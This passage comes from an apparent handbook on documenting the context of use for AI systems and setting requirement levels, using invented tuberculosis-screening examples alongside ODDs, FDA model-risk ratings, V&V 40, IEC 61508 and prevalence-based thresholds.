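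Language models can help write the cards, but they may introduce errors in the fields on context. Toma and colleagues instructed one to reorganise the 48 cards into Mitchell's template without adding anything. They had to correct the field for intended users in 15 of them, because the tool had misread the original card or inferred users it did not mention. They regard such additions as vague and easy to spot, which is true for someone who has the original card. A deployer who sees only the new card has no reason to doubt them, but would at least know to ask about an empty field. The tool used a Google model from January 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

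### Use case cards

Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2024), in *Use case cards*, begin with how the system will be used instead of with the model. To suit the EU AI Act, they adapted a form of documentation from the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for software design. Each card has a diagram, showing who interacts with the system and through which functions, and a table. The table describes the context of use and the scope, for which they recommend at most 100 words each. It also lists the main user, other stakeholders, the normal course of events, what happens when something goes wrong, and open issues, including foreseeable misuse. Three more fields help determine the legal risk level: the type of product, the application area, and whether the system is a safety component.

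The main example is a phone app that describes the surroundings to people with visual impairments. The user presses a button on a pair of goggles to take a picture, and the app reads out a description, which can include the names of friends it recognises. Filling in the card showed that the diagram had to include strangers who happen to be in the picture and have not given consent. It also showed that face recognition put the app in an application area that the drafts of the Act treated as high-risk, so a developer who wanted to avoid that category would have to remove the function.

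Eleven experts tried out three completed cards. On five-point scales, they rated the cards 4.09 on average for ease of understanding and 3.82 for helping them judge the risk level. Five of the eleven thought an important field was missing, and some had trouble telling the system apart from its use cases. All eleven already worked on trustworthy AI and policy, so the study gives little evidence of how a small software company or a health authority would cope with the form. Hupont and colleagues also worked from drafts of the Act. Parliament and Council have since changed the definition of a safety component, so an old card's answer about whether a system is one may no longer be right.

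*AI Cards* (2024) has a similar purpose but pairs each human-readable card with a machine-readable version. A regulator could then search thousands of cards with software, provided developers filled in the fields the same way.

A use case card shows who does what with an output much better than a model card does, and this is where the clinic and the van differ. But the template has no dedicated field for a measurable limit. If a card covered images too dark for the software to read, it would list them under things that can go wrong, without giving a minimum brightness.

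### The operational design domain

Makers of self-driving cars need such figures because a car has to determine for itself whether it can continue. They use the operational design domain (ODD), the measurable conditions within which a system should be able to work. The term comes from J3016, a vocabulary of driving automation from the engineering association SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, reproduces the definition from the 2018 edition of J3016. The conditions can include weather, geography and time of day, and certain kinds of traffic or road may have to be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD*, an online entry on the term, gives as one example a driverless vehicle that works only in a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

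In the University of York's guidance on autonomous vehicles, the operational design domain (ODD) is part of a step-by-step argument for safety. The vehicle must operate safely within the conditions the ODD defines and detect when they no longer hold. It must then reach a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver or stopping. A developer that cannot show the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions may have to narrow them.

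J3016 defines the ODD but doesn't specify how to write one. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a taxonomy with three main branches. Scenery covers fixed features such as roads, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself. Each branch divides into finer attributes, and developers can add their own if they give an objective way to measure them.

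One rule in the standard would improve many descriptions outside the car industry. If a developer lists a broad attribute, the ODD automatically includes everything beneath it in the taxonomy. A developer that lists "rainfall" therefore claims that its car can handle a downpour. If the car can handle only light rain, the developer has to state a limit in the ODD, such as less than 2.5 mm per hour.

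Limits can also depend on each other or on time. In ISO's examples, one ODD limits a car to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain, and another allows heavy rain for up to two minutes.

ISO distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where somebody wants to use the vehicle. The two are related much as a developer's intended purpose is to a deployer's context of use. When the target includes conditions outside the ODD, the vehicle needs extra measures to deal with them. A city council can write an ODD into its procurement documents and ask suppliers to meet it, and a health authority could do the same for its vans.

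A car's operational design domain leaves out most of what the ergonomics standards cover. ISO excludes the role of the human driver or dispatcher from the domain's definition and asks only that they be able to understand that definition. This makes sense while a vehicle is driving itself. For diagnostic software, the same exclusion would leave out the doctor, whose presence is the main difference between the clinic and the van.

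### From a condition to a test

The same steps work for the van. Suppose the software company knows that its product needs "good images". Two radiographers could disagree about whether an image meets that condition. The company's engineers first find out which properties of an image, called parameters, change the software's results. They might learn that the software misses more cases when the edge of a lung is outside the frame or when the image has too few pixels.

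Next, they give each parameter a range. They could take images of known cases, reduce the resolution in stages and record where sensitivity begins to fall. If sensitivity holds steady down to 1,800 pixels a side and then drops, they might set the limit at 2,000 to leave a margin. The range for the lungs is simpler, since both must be entirely in the frame.

Testers can use a range to choose which cases to test. ISO recommends testing inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. For a lower age limit of 15, testers would check the software's accuracy on people well above the limit and separately on those aged 15 and 16, because a good average for all ages could hide poor results near the limit. They would also submit images of 14-year-olds, which the software should refuse. Even a correct diagnosis would count as a failure, because the software would have accepted a patient for whom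 nobody had shown it to be reliable.

Finally, the system can check during use that conditions are within the range. A car compares its surroundings with its ODD and, when it is about to leave the ODD, slows down, asks a human to take over or stops safely. The tuberculosis software could read the patient's age and the model of the X-ray machine from the image file, count the pixels and look for the outline of both lungs. If the image failed any of these checks, the radiographer would take another, and if that failed too, a radiologist elsewhere would read it.

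Some parameters, such as the share of people with tuberculosis, describe a population and cannot be read from a single image. Among the people the van screens, 1% have the disease. The software flags 306 of every 1,000, of whom 9 have it, and misses 1 case. If the van moved to a district where 5% had the disease, the software would flag 330, of whom 45 would have it, and miss 5 cases. The share of people flagged would hardly change, so a manager who watched only that figure would probably not notice the difference. The programme would have to count confirmed cases instead, which takes weeks.

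### Machine learning in aviation

Pai, Escorihuela and colleagues (2023) adapt the ODD to machine learning in aviation in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*. Developers of road vehicles derive an ODD from scenarios, whereas Pai and colleagues start from data. They set out the dimensions along which engineers can define each parameter and sort the data involved into categories. This suits systems that learn from examples, because the training examples may cover some parts of a permitted range densely and others hardly at all.

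In Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance for two levels of machine-learning applications, the lower of which enhances what people can do. A central idea is "learning assurance", evidence that the learning process has produced a reliable model. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a framework aligned with this guidance and applies it to PYCASX, a system for avoiding mid-air collisions that uses neural networks for compression. This produced an operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learning component itself, which is more detailed than other ODDs for the same use. The added detail gives testers more information but does not prove that the system is safe.

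A separate ODD for the component would also help in the van. The programme's limits are defined by people and places, but the model receives only pixel values. A healthy 40-year-old on an ordinary day is well within those limits. But if a new X-ray machine compresses its files in a way that blurs fine detail, her image may be unlike anything in the training data, and no limit on age or location would exclude it.

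### When to use words and when to use limits

Measurable limits work best for physical surroundings and equipment. An instrument can measure the temperature or the resolution, people can agree on the result, and software can act on it in time. A limit is worth setting only if the system performs differently on either side of it, and somebody has to test that by experiment. Without such experiments, the developer is likely to choose parameters because they are easy to measure.

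The organisational and human parts of the context mostly need to be described in words. For example, whether a nurse feels able to question the software depends on her training, her manager and the length of the queue. A programme could set a numerical requirement, such as two hours of training, but she could meet it and still be afraid to speak up. The number is a useful minimum, but it would be misleading to use it in place of the description.

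Most systems need both a description and limits, and each should refer to the other. If a limit triggers a second reading by a radiologist, the description has to identify the radiologist and specify how soon she will read the image. If the description includes van visits to mines, somebody should ask whether lungs scarred by dust need a separate limit.

### A context sheet for the screening van

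The sheet below applies these methods to the community screening programme. Its values are invented, like the rest of the example, and none is a medical recommendation.

| Item | Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide which people who come to the van need further tests for tuberculosis of the lungs | Compare with the developer's instructions |
| Effect of the output | Flagged: staff view the image and arrange a sputum test. Cleared: the person goes home and nobody views the image | Observe a working day |
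| Users | Two radiographers, one nurse, one technician off site | Staff and training records |
| People affected | Everyone X-rayed, their households, laboratory staff | Interviews and community meetings |
| Workload | 150 people a day, three minutes each | Daily count |
| Follow-up capacity | 20 sputum tests a day | Laboratory records |
| Age | 15 or over | Software reads the image file and refuses younger patients |
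| X-ray machine | Two named portable models | Software reads the image file |
| Image quality | Frontal view, both lungs fully in frame, at least 2,000 × 2,000 pixels | Automatic check, with one retake |
| Body weight | Up to 100 kg on battery power; no limit on mains power | Radiographer |
| Temperature in the van | 10–35 °C | Thermometer |
| Share of people with tuberculosis | 0.5–2% | Confirmed cases, every three months |
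| If a limit is not met | A radiologist reads the image within two days | Monthly sample |
| Out of scope | Children under 15, people already in treatment, patients referred because of symptoms, detection of other diseases | Questions at registration |
| Foreseeable misuse | Employers ask for a "cleared" result as a health certificate; staff skip sputum tests when the queue is long | Spot checks and complaints |
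| Known gaps | No results for people with HIV or for miners with dust-scarred lungs | Local testing |
| Owner and review | Medical director; every six months, and after any change of machine, software or route | Dated signature |

The sheet can expose a problem before anyone tests the software. With 150 people a day, the programme should expect about 46 flags, but the laboratory can process only 20 sputum tests. Unless staff can safely dismiss more than half of the flagged images by eye, a queue will form on the first day and grow. The programme has to find more laboratory capacity, screen fewer people or ask for a higher specificity. A model card would include neither the workload nor the laboratory's capacity, and the problem is visible only when the two are recorded together.

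The entry on employers concerns a harm that no limit could prevent. A person whom the software wrongly clears might use the result to get a job in a crowded kitchen. The programme could reduce this risk at almost no cost by printing on the result slip that it is not a certificate of health.

### How descriptions fail

The most common fault is probably stating the purpose too broadly. "Supports the diagnosis of chest disease" would cover the clinic, the van, a children's ward and an emergency department, which have four different sets of requirements. A developer selling a medical device in Europe has some reason to be careful, because it must show that the device is good enough for every use it states. Somebody who uploads a free model to a public library usually has no such obligation, and a broad statement may attract more users. Deployers can protect themselves by treating every stated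 purpose, like "rainfall" in the car standard, as a claim about everything the words include, and then asking for the evidence.

Another fault is to leave out people who are affected by the system but never use it. In the van, a healthy person whom the software flags may lose a day's wages while waiting for a test, and neighbours may avoid her before the result arrives. Including her in the description adds requirements that would otherwise be missing, such as giving results in private. It also strengthens the case for higher specificity, because a false alarm harms her as well as using up a test. NIST recommends working with community groups to decide the limits of acceptable deployment, and these groups are more likely than a software company to know how a flag would affect someone in a particular village.

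A description that is accurate for one setting can also be reused unchanged when the software is deployed in another. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, which NIST lists among its references, call this the "portability trap". They define it as a failure to understand that a technical solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. Programmers are especially prone to it because their profession values code that works anywhere, and they make code portable by leaving out details specific to one setting.

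One of the cards by Hupont and colleagues describes a camera that takes a picture only when everyone in front of it is smiling, which is harmless at a birthday party. They report that an employer used a similar system to let workers through the front door or print documents only if they smiled. Management said it wanted a positive atmosphere, while some workers felt it was manipulating their emotions. The detector may have been just as accurate at the office as at a party, but the consequences of not smiling were different.

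Measurable limits offer little protection against this trap. Suppose a government moves the tuberculosis van to a centre for asylum seekers. The machine is the same, everyone is over 15, the images are sharp and 1% of the people have the disease, so every automatic check passes. But the people there may be unable to refuse the X-ray, and being flagged could lead to weeks of isolation or delay their asylum case. The programme would need stronger requirements for transparency, privacy and the right to a second opinion, and only the written parts of the sheet would show this. A change of route is therefore one of the events that trigger a review.

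### Can anyone describe a context completely?

A sceptic could object that a full description of context is impossible, because any real setting has endless features and nobody knows in advance which of them will matter. ISO admits that, in practice, no ODD can cover everything that may occur where a vehicle operates, even though most road conditions are physical. Organisations and communities are harder to describe than roads, and they change in response to the system. NIST is honest to include "unknown contextual factors" in its list, but that entry is difficult to fill in. There is also a danger that completing a neat sheet will make people feel they understand a place when they don't.

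As the objection says, a description of the context can't be complete, but a decision rarely needs it to be. The programme can see that 46 flags a day will overwhelm a laboratory that can do 20 tests without knowing everything about the van. It needs to know the features that would change its choice, and to have a way to cope when it has missed one. ISO follows this reasoning for vehicles, saying that developers should draw the boundary objectively, plan what the vehicle will do when it leaves that boundary, and keep the list of attributes open to additions.

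Recording a gap in testing is also more useful than leaving it out. If the sheet records that nobody has tested the software on people with HIV, the programme can send their images to a radiologist until it has test results. Without the entry, staff would treat the software's clearance of these patients like any other.

This reply is stronger for cars than for the van. A car that meets unexpected fog can often detect that something is wrong and slow down, and an accident is hard to overlook. When the van's software wrongly clears a woman because of a feature that nobody listed, she goes home and the system registers no error, so a plan for known gaps cannot help her. The programme would learn of the problem only by looking for it. For instance, a radiologist could read a random sample of cleared images, and the programme could add whatever the missed cases have in common to the sheet.

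## Deciding how strict each requirement must be

Two facts on the context sheet mostly determine how strict the requirements for the van should be. Nobody views the images that the software clears, and a person it wrongly clears may become seriously ill and infect others. Most schemes for setting requirement levels start from similar facts about how much a decision depends on the AI system and how bad a wrong decision would be. These schemes give more guidance on how strong the evidence must be than on how well the system must perform.

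### The FDA's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides the most complete scheme in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and office tasks such as drafting a submission. The tuberculosis software is more like a medical device, for which the FDA refers companies to other guidance, but the method suits any case where an AI output contributes to a decision.

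According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency could draw on more than 500 submissions with AI components that its drug centre handled between 2016 and 2023, and on over 800 comments on an earlier discussion paper. Henderson's *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* notes that the guidance is still a draft, although the comment period closed in April 2025. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner who championed AI and the agency's chief AI officer have both left. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority. The guidance would not be binding even if the FDA finalized it.

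The framework has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible in that role.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the role.

The FDA uses "context of use" to mean the model's role, which is much narrower than what ergonomists mean by it. The FDA's meaning covers what the model does and what other evidence the company will use alongside it, but not the heat in the van or the length of the queue. Those conditions affect the rating only if they change how people use the output.

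Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to everything else that informs the decision. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm if the decision is wrong, and the FDA recommends considering both the severity and likelihood of that harm. A company should rate the consequence without considering how it uses the model, because a safeguard could otherwise count twice by lowering both ratings.

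The FDA takes two hypothetical examples through the first three steps. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants from their initial characteristics and laboratory values, and to send those participants home after a dose. Nothing else will inform that choice, so the model's influence is high. The consequence is also high, because a participant wrongly classed as low-risk could have the reaction at home without proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

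Drug B is an injectable medicine in multidose vials. An AI system checks the fill level of every vial from images. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But before releasing each batch, the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials. The FDA therefore considers the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

Model risk then determines how much evidence the company needs. For some low-risk models, the FDA may request only minimal information about the design, data, training and testing. For a high-risk model, it may request all of this and more. The performance criteria should also be stricter, though the FDA gives no figures for how much.

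The plan should explain how the company kept its test data independent of its development data, for instance by taking the test data from another clinical trial or health system. Performance estimates should come with confidence intervals. If a person works with the model, the company should evaluate the two as a team. For the clinic, the company would measure how many cases the doctor finds when she can see the software's result, since the software's 90% sensitivity does not measure whether she notices the 10% of cases it misses.

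If the evidence is too weak, the FDA lists several remedies in step 7. The company can add other kinds of evidence, so that less depends on the model. It can test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. It can also reject or revise the model's role. The screening programme could pay a radiologist to read every cleared image, which would lower the software's influence. It could also change the software's role by using it only to decide which images a radiologist reads first.

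The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with the agency early. If a company rates its model as medium risk and learns only after a year of testing that the FDA considers it high risk, the company may have to repeat much of the work.

### One model in two roles

The FDA took the question, the role and the risk rating from *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), an engineering standard usually known as V&V 40. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote it for computer models of medical devices. Its principle is that a model should be more credible the more heavily a decision relies on it and the worse the consequences if that decision is wrong.

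*In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains that the standard divides the evidence into three categories. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, validation compares its results with measurements, and applicability concerns how relevant those measurements are to the model's role. For example, a model of a hip implant might agree closely with tests on synthetic bone, although its role is to predict what happens in patients. Viceconti and colleagues advise aiming for sufficient rigour rather than the most complex model possible, because a complex model needs more inputs, some of which may be very uncertain.

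The standard, V&V 40, was written with physics-based models in mind. A learned system has no governing equations to check its answers against, which helps to explain why the FDA adopted the standard's risk rating but wrote its own list of evidence about data and training. The FDA's older guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), is final and recommends V&V 40, but MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* notes that the guidance does not apply to stand-alone machine learning.

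A recent case from orthopaedics closely resembles the problem of the clinic and the van, because it involves one model in two roles. Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, simulated the bending of titanium plates that surgeons use to repair broken ribs. In the first role, the simulation was the only evidence on whether changing the number of screw holes would weaken a plate. In the second, it supplemented physical tests of plates with new shapes. Park and Lee rated the consequence as medium in both roles, since a broken plate could injure a patient or require another operation. They rated the simulation's influence as high in the first role and medium in the second.

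Following the grades in V&V 40, they required the simulation to be within 5% of the physical measurements for the stand-alone role and within 10% for the supplementary one. Reducing the influence by one step doubled the permitted error. When they bent four real plates of the existing design, the simulation differed from the measurements by at most 4.74%, so it met the stricter limit.

Park and Lee did not run separate, lighter checks for the supplementary role. The standard's grades are cumulative, so work that satisfies a higher grade also satisfies the lower ones. The tuberculosis company could test to the stricter requirements for the van and use much of the same evidence for the clinic. It would still need to show that its results apply to both groups of patients.

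### Integrity levels in functional safety

Engineers of industrial safety systems go further and attach a failure rate to each level. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, covers electrical and electronic systems used to prevent accidents, such as one that closes a valve when tank pressure gets too high.

The engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety function, and decide how often they could tolerate it. Suppose a tank would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years. The shut-off system must reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it has to act. That limit puts the system in the second of four safety integrity levels.

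| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure each time the function has to act (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demands) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The FDA framework lacks this kind of calculation, which turns the harm people will tolerate into a number the system must meet. Unfortunately, the numbers are a poor fit for machine learning. If the van screens 150 people in an eight-hour day and 1% of them are ill, the tuberculosis software would miss a case about once every 53 working hours. Even level 1 allows no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. A radiologist would also fall far short of that, because some early cases barely show on an X-ray.

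Part of the difficulty is that the failure rates mainly describe hardware, which breaks at random. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of similar valves. Software does not wear out, and the same input generally produces the same mistake. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies mainly on development methods, such as a complete specification and systematic code tests, with stricter methods at higher levels. These methods reveal much less about a neural network. Processing a single image can run every line of its code without showing whether the network has learned to recognise tuberculosis.

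Learned errors also tend to cluster. If the software cannot recognise the disease in lungs scarred by dust, it will miss many cases in a mining town and perform well elsewhere, so an average failure rate would understate the risk in the town and overstate it elsewhere. A second copy of the software as a backup would not help, because it would miss the same people.

A very low failure rate is also hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than one case in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 confirmed cases with no misses. At 1% prevalence, the van would have to screen 300,000 people to find that many.

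The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 discourages using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469 (2024), is more open to AI but sets no new failure rates for it. It classifies AI by how a system uses it, for example whether it can make automatic decisions within a safety function, and by how far existing safety methods can cover the technology. Where those methods are not enough, one option is to have a conventional component keep the AI within safe limits. A follow-up project, TS 22440, aims to develop the report into requirements.

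For the van, an integrity level may best suit the conventional software around the network. Engineers can fully specify the check that rejects an image of a 14-year-old or one with too few pixels, and test it by ordinary methods, which they cannot do for the judgement about whether a shadow on a lung is tuberculosis.

### The European drafts on acceptable risk and logging

The two relevant European standards are still drafts, and neither has a table of failure rates. In prEN 18228, CEN requires developers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Risk here combines the probability of harm and its severity. Developers need criteria for each residual risk and for the overall residual risk, presumably because several tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable one.

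An objective criterion can be strict or lenient. CEN defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something and that people can obtain by observation, measurement or testing. A limit of one missed case per 1,000 people screened and a limit of five are both objective in the sense that anyone can check them. The draft has an annex on the evidence behind such criteria and another on criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but the developer still chooses the level.

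The draft limits that choice in two ways. It requires the developer to take account of the state of the art, meaning what people in the field generally accept as good practice. If most competing products miss 5% of cases, a company would have trouble defending a criterion that tolerates 10%. The draft also leaves out risks to the organisation itself, whereas under V&V 40 the adverse outcomes of a wrong decision can include lost revenue or damage to a company's reputation, as Viceconti and colleagues explain. A developer that mixed these with harm to patients could end up with stricter requirements for an embarrassing error than for a dangerous one that nobody would trace back to it.

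In prEN 18229-1, CEN ties a logging requirement directly to a feature of the harm, without an overall risk score. The developer answers a table of questions about each hazardous situation to find out which extra requirements apply. The first question is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the developer must ensure that logs last until people can identify the harm and attribute it.

Untreated tuberculosis can permanently damage the lungs, so an error by the software can cause permanent harm. Suppose the software in the van wrongly clears a woman in March, and a hospital diagnoses her the following January. To find out what went wrong, the programme would need a log from ten months earlier, so keeping logs for only the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for deployers would not be enough. A doctor's presence in the clinic makes this harm less likely, but it can still be permanent, so the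 same rule applies there.

### Rating the clinic and the van

Applying the FDA's method to the running example starts with separating the two decisions made on the van, which are sending somebody home and sending somebody for a sputum test. The software has a different influence on each.

| Decision | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic: conclude that a patient does not have tuberculosis | Low: a doctor reads every image | High: untreated illness, infection of others | Medium |
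| Clinic: investigate a patient further | Low: the doctor decides | Low: an extra test for somebody already under care | Low |
| Van: send a person home | High: nobody views the image | High: untreated illness, infection of others | High |
| Van: send a person for a sputum test | Medium: staff view the image first | Low to medium: lost wages, worry, gossip | Low to medium |

The consequence of missing a case is high in both settings because the illness is the same, so only the software's influence on the decision differs. The clinic's lower risk rating depends entirely on the doctor reading the images as carefully as she would without the software. If she starts skipping images the software has cleared, the clinic's model risk rises to that of the van, even though nobody has changed the software or the instructions.

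A higher model risk does not make every requirement stricter. The following levels are again invented.

| Characteristic | Clinic | Van | Why it changes or stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Evidence from one independent set of clinic images | Evidence from several sites, including people without symptoms | Nobody else can find a missed case in the van |
| Specificity | Modest | Strict | The laboratory can do only 20 tests a day |
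| Robustness to poor images | A warning to the doctor | Automatic refusal | The doctor can see that an image is poor |
| Fairness | Checks for the main patient groups, with a review after launch | Separate results for each group before launch | A doctor may notice cases that the software misses in one group |
| Human oversight | Enough time for the doctor's own reading | A replacement for that reading | Nobody can override a clearance in the van |
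| Logging | Until missed cases come to light | The same rule, probably over a longer period | The harm is irreversible in both |
| Privacy of stored images | Strict | Strict | The records are equally sensitive |
| Protection against tampering | Strict | Strict | An intruder could alter results for many patients in either setting |

The last two rows stay the same because privacy and security depend on what the system holds and who might attack it. The FDA leaves cybersecurity risk out of its guidance for drugs but advises companies to consider it. An organisation that used model risk to set every requirement could give the clinic's patient records weaker protection merely because a doctor reads the images.

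A scheme that rates one decision at a time can also miss a harm that arises only from many decisions. A false alarm in the van has a fairly mild consequence for each person, so under the matrix the specificity requirement can be lenient. But together the false alarms would overwhelm the laboratory, and people who really have tuberculosis would wait in the same queue.

### Can the ratings be trusted?

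Categories such as "high" are broad enough to hide large differences. A van that screens 1,000 people a year would miss about one case, while a national programme that screens a million would miss about 1,000. The model risk is high for both because nobody views the cleared images and a missed case is dangerous. It seems reasonable to demand much more evidence from the national programme, but the rating alone gives no reason to do so.

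The FDA's vial example also rests on a questionable rating of the AI system's influence. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 vials in a batch contain too little and the manufacturer measures 20. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is about 2%. Sampling would catch a machine that underfills every vial, but the AI system is almost the only check for isolated faults, so its influence on those is much closer to high than to low.

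The screening programme could make the same mistake. If a radiologist reads a random 5% of the cleared images, she will catch at most one in 20 of the people whom the software wrongly cleared. The sample is still worth reading, but it would not justify reducing the software's influence from high to medium. To justify that, she would have to read all the images, or a selection that contains most of the missed cases.

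Two careful people can also rate the same use differently, because assessing model risk takes expertise and judgement, as the FDA acknowledges. One could argue that the consequence is higher in the clinic than in the van, because 20% of clinic patients are ill and a wrong conclusion is more likely. The other could reply that clinic patients have symptoms and will come back if they get worse, whereas a person from the van thinks she is healthy. Both arguments follow the FDA's advice to consider severity and likelihood.

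The orthopaedic studies contain similar choices. Park and Lee rated the consequence as medium for a device in the second-highest of Korea's four risk classes, though another team might have rated it high. Park and Lee also used professional judgement to choose the required grade for each of 23 factors. *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* reports that the researchers had to adapt the target for each factor because V&V 40 has two to four grades, depending on the factor, while the FDA's scheme has five levels. These cases show which steps depend on judgement, but they do not measure how often raters disagree or by how much.

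Disagreement matters more because the errors are not random. Developers usually make the first rating, and a lower one saves them money. The tuberculosis company could point out that a nurse is always present in the van and rate the software's influence there as medium. But her presence is irrelevant because she never sees the images that the software clears. Under prEN 18228, a developer would also set the criteria for judging its own residual risk.

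Written reasons are a partial remedy. Park and Lee report that two of their five results differed from the measurements by more than the estimated uncertainty could explain. They accepted the model anyway, because both differences were under 5% and the grade they had chosen required agreement only on the key comparisons. Readers who think this too generous can see what Park and Lee did and argue with it, which would be impossible if the two had published only "medium risk, requirements met".

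Reasons help only if somebody with the power to object reads them. The FDA can challenge a rating before the company starts testing, and its reviewers can compare it with ratings from other companies. However, the company can keep some assessment reports in its own files unless the FDA asks for them. Review also depends on having enough experienced staff, so the departures at the agency could weaken it. For the van, a similar check would be a rating by people who gain nothing from the sale, such as a radiologist and a public health officer from another district. They should rate the use before they see the company's answer, so that it doesn't influence theirs.

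Sector standards can remove some of the choice. Once V&V 40 links medium-high risk to a 5% limit, a company with that rating has less room to argue for 8%. Such standards work best where many organisations use similar products in similar ways and can learn from one another's failures, as with pressure valves or bone plates. Somebody still has to decide which risk level applies, and a developer that wants an easier limit can try to get it by rating the influence lower. A standard for tuberculosis screening could prevent this by fixing the rating too, so that any use in which nobody views the cleared images counts as high risk, regardless of the developer's own assessment.

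## Setting thresholds and resolving conflicts between requirements

A "strict" specificity requirement for the screening van needs a number before anyone can test software against it. The right number depends on the context of use rather than the software, specifically on how common tuberculosis is among the people tested and how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

### Positive predictive value

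The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. A nurse needs this figure when she tells somebody what a flag means, and she can't get it from sensitivity and specificity alone. It also depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

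The numerator is the number of true flags, and the denominator is the number of all flags. With 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the two settings compare as follows.

| | Clinic | Van |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| People with tuberculosis | 200 | 100 |
| True flags | 180 | 90 |
| False flags | 240 | 2,970 |
| Positive predictive value | 43% | 3% |
| Cleared people who are ill | 20 of 580 (3.4%) | 10 of 6,940 (0.14%) |

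Patients whom the software flags are much more likely to be ill in the clinic than in the van. Patients it clears are also more likely to be ill in the clinic, where about one in 29 of them is, so the doctor there has good reason to keep reading their images.

Suppose the programme wants a positive predictive value of 10% in the van, at the same sensitivity. The 90 true flags must then be a tenth of all flags, so at most 810 flags can be false. Since 810 is 8.2% of the 9,900 healthy people, the software needs a specificity of about 92%. Raising sensitivity instead would hardly help, because even software that found every case would have a predictive value of only 3.3% if its specificity stayed at 70%.

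The laboratory can run at most 20 sputum tests for every 150 people screened, so if every flagged person needs a test, specificity has to be at least 87.4%. A requirement should also state the prevalence it assumes. If the programme succeeds and prevalence falls to 0.5%, the positive predictive value of software with 92% specificity will fall to about 5%, even though the software hasn't changed.

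### From costs to a decision threshold

Software of this kind usually gives each image a score, and the deployer sets the decision threshold. A lower threshold finds more cases but also causes more false alarms. Choosing the threshold is simple if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning, for example, that 5% of the people given a 5% chance of disease have it.

Call a person's probability of disease *p*, the cost of a false alarm *F* and the cost of a miss *M*. Clearing her has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, because she may be ill. Flagging her has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because she may be healthy. Flagging is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

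*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm, so both can be measured in money, weeks of illness or any other common unit. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The software should therefore clear a woman with a 4% chance of tuberculosis at the first ratio and flag her at the second. Clearing her has an expected harm of 0.36 false alarms at the first ratio and 3.96 at the second, while flagging her has an expected harm of 0.96 at either ratio.

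The rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, or that *F* and *M* measure only the extra cost of a wrong decision. It also assumes that a mistake is equally bad for everyone, although missing a man who works in a crowded kitchen is probably worse than missing one who lives alone. Finally, it treats each flag as independent of the others, which is false in the van once the laboratory is full, because the twenty-first test of the day delays somebody else's.

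Calibration is the weakest assumption, since a score calibrated in one setting will usually be wrong in another. An image that is equally typical of ill and healthy people carries no information about disease, so a clinic patient's chance of disease stays at 20% and a van visitor's at 1%. With a threshold of 5%, the software should flag the patient and clear the visitor, even if their images are identical.

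### WHO's accuracy targets

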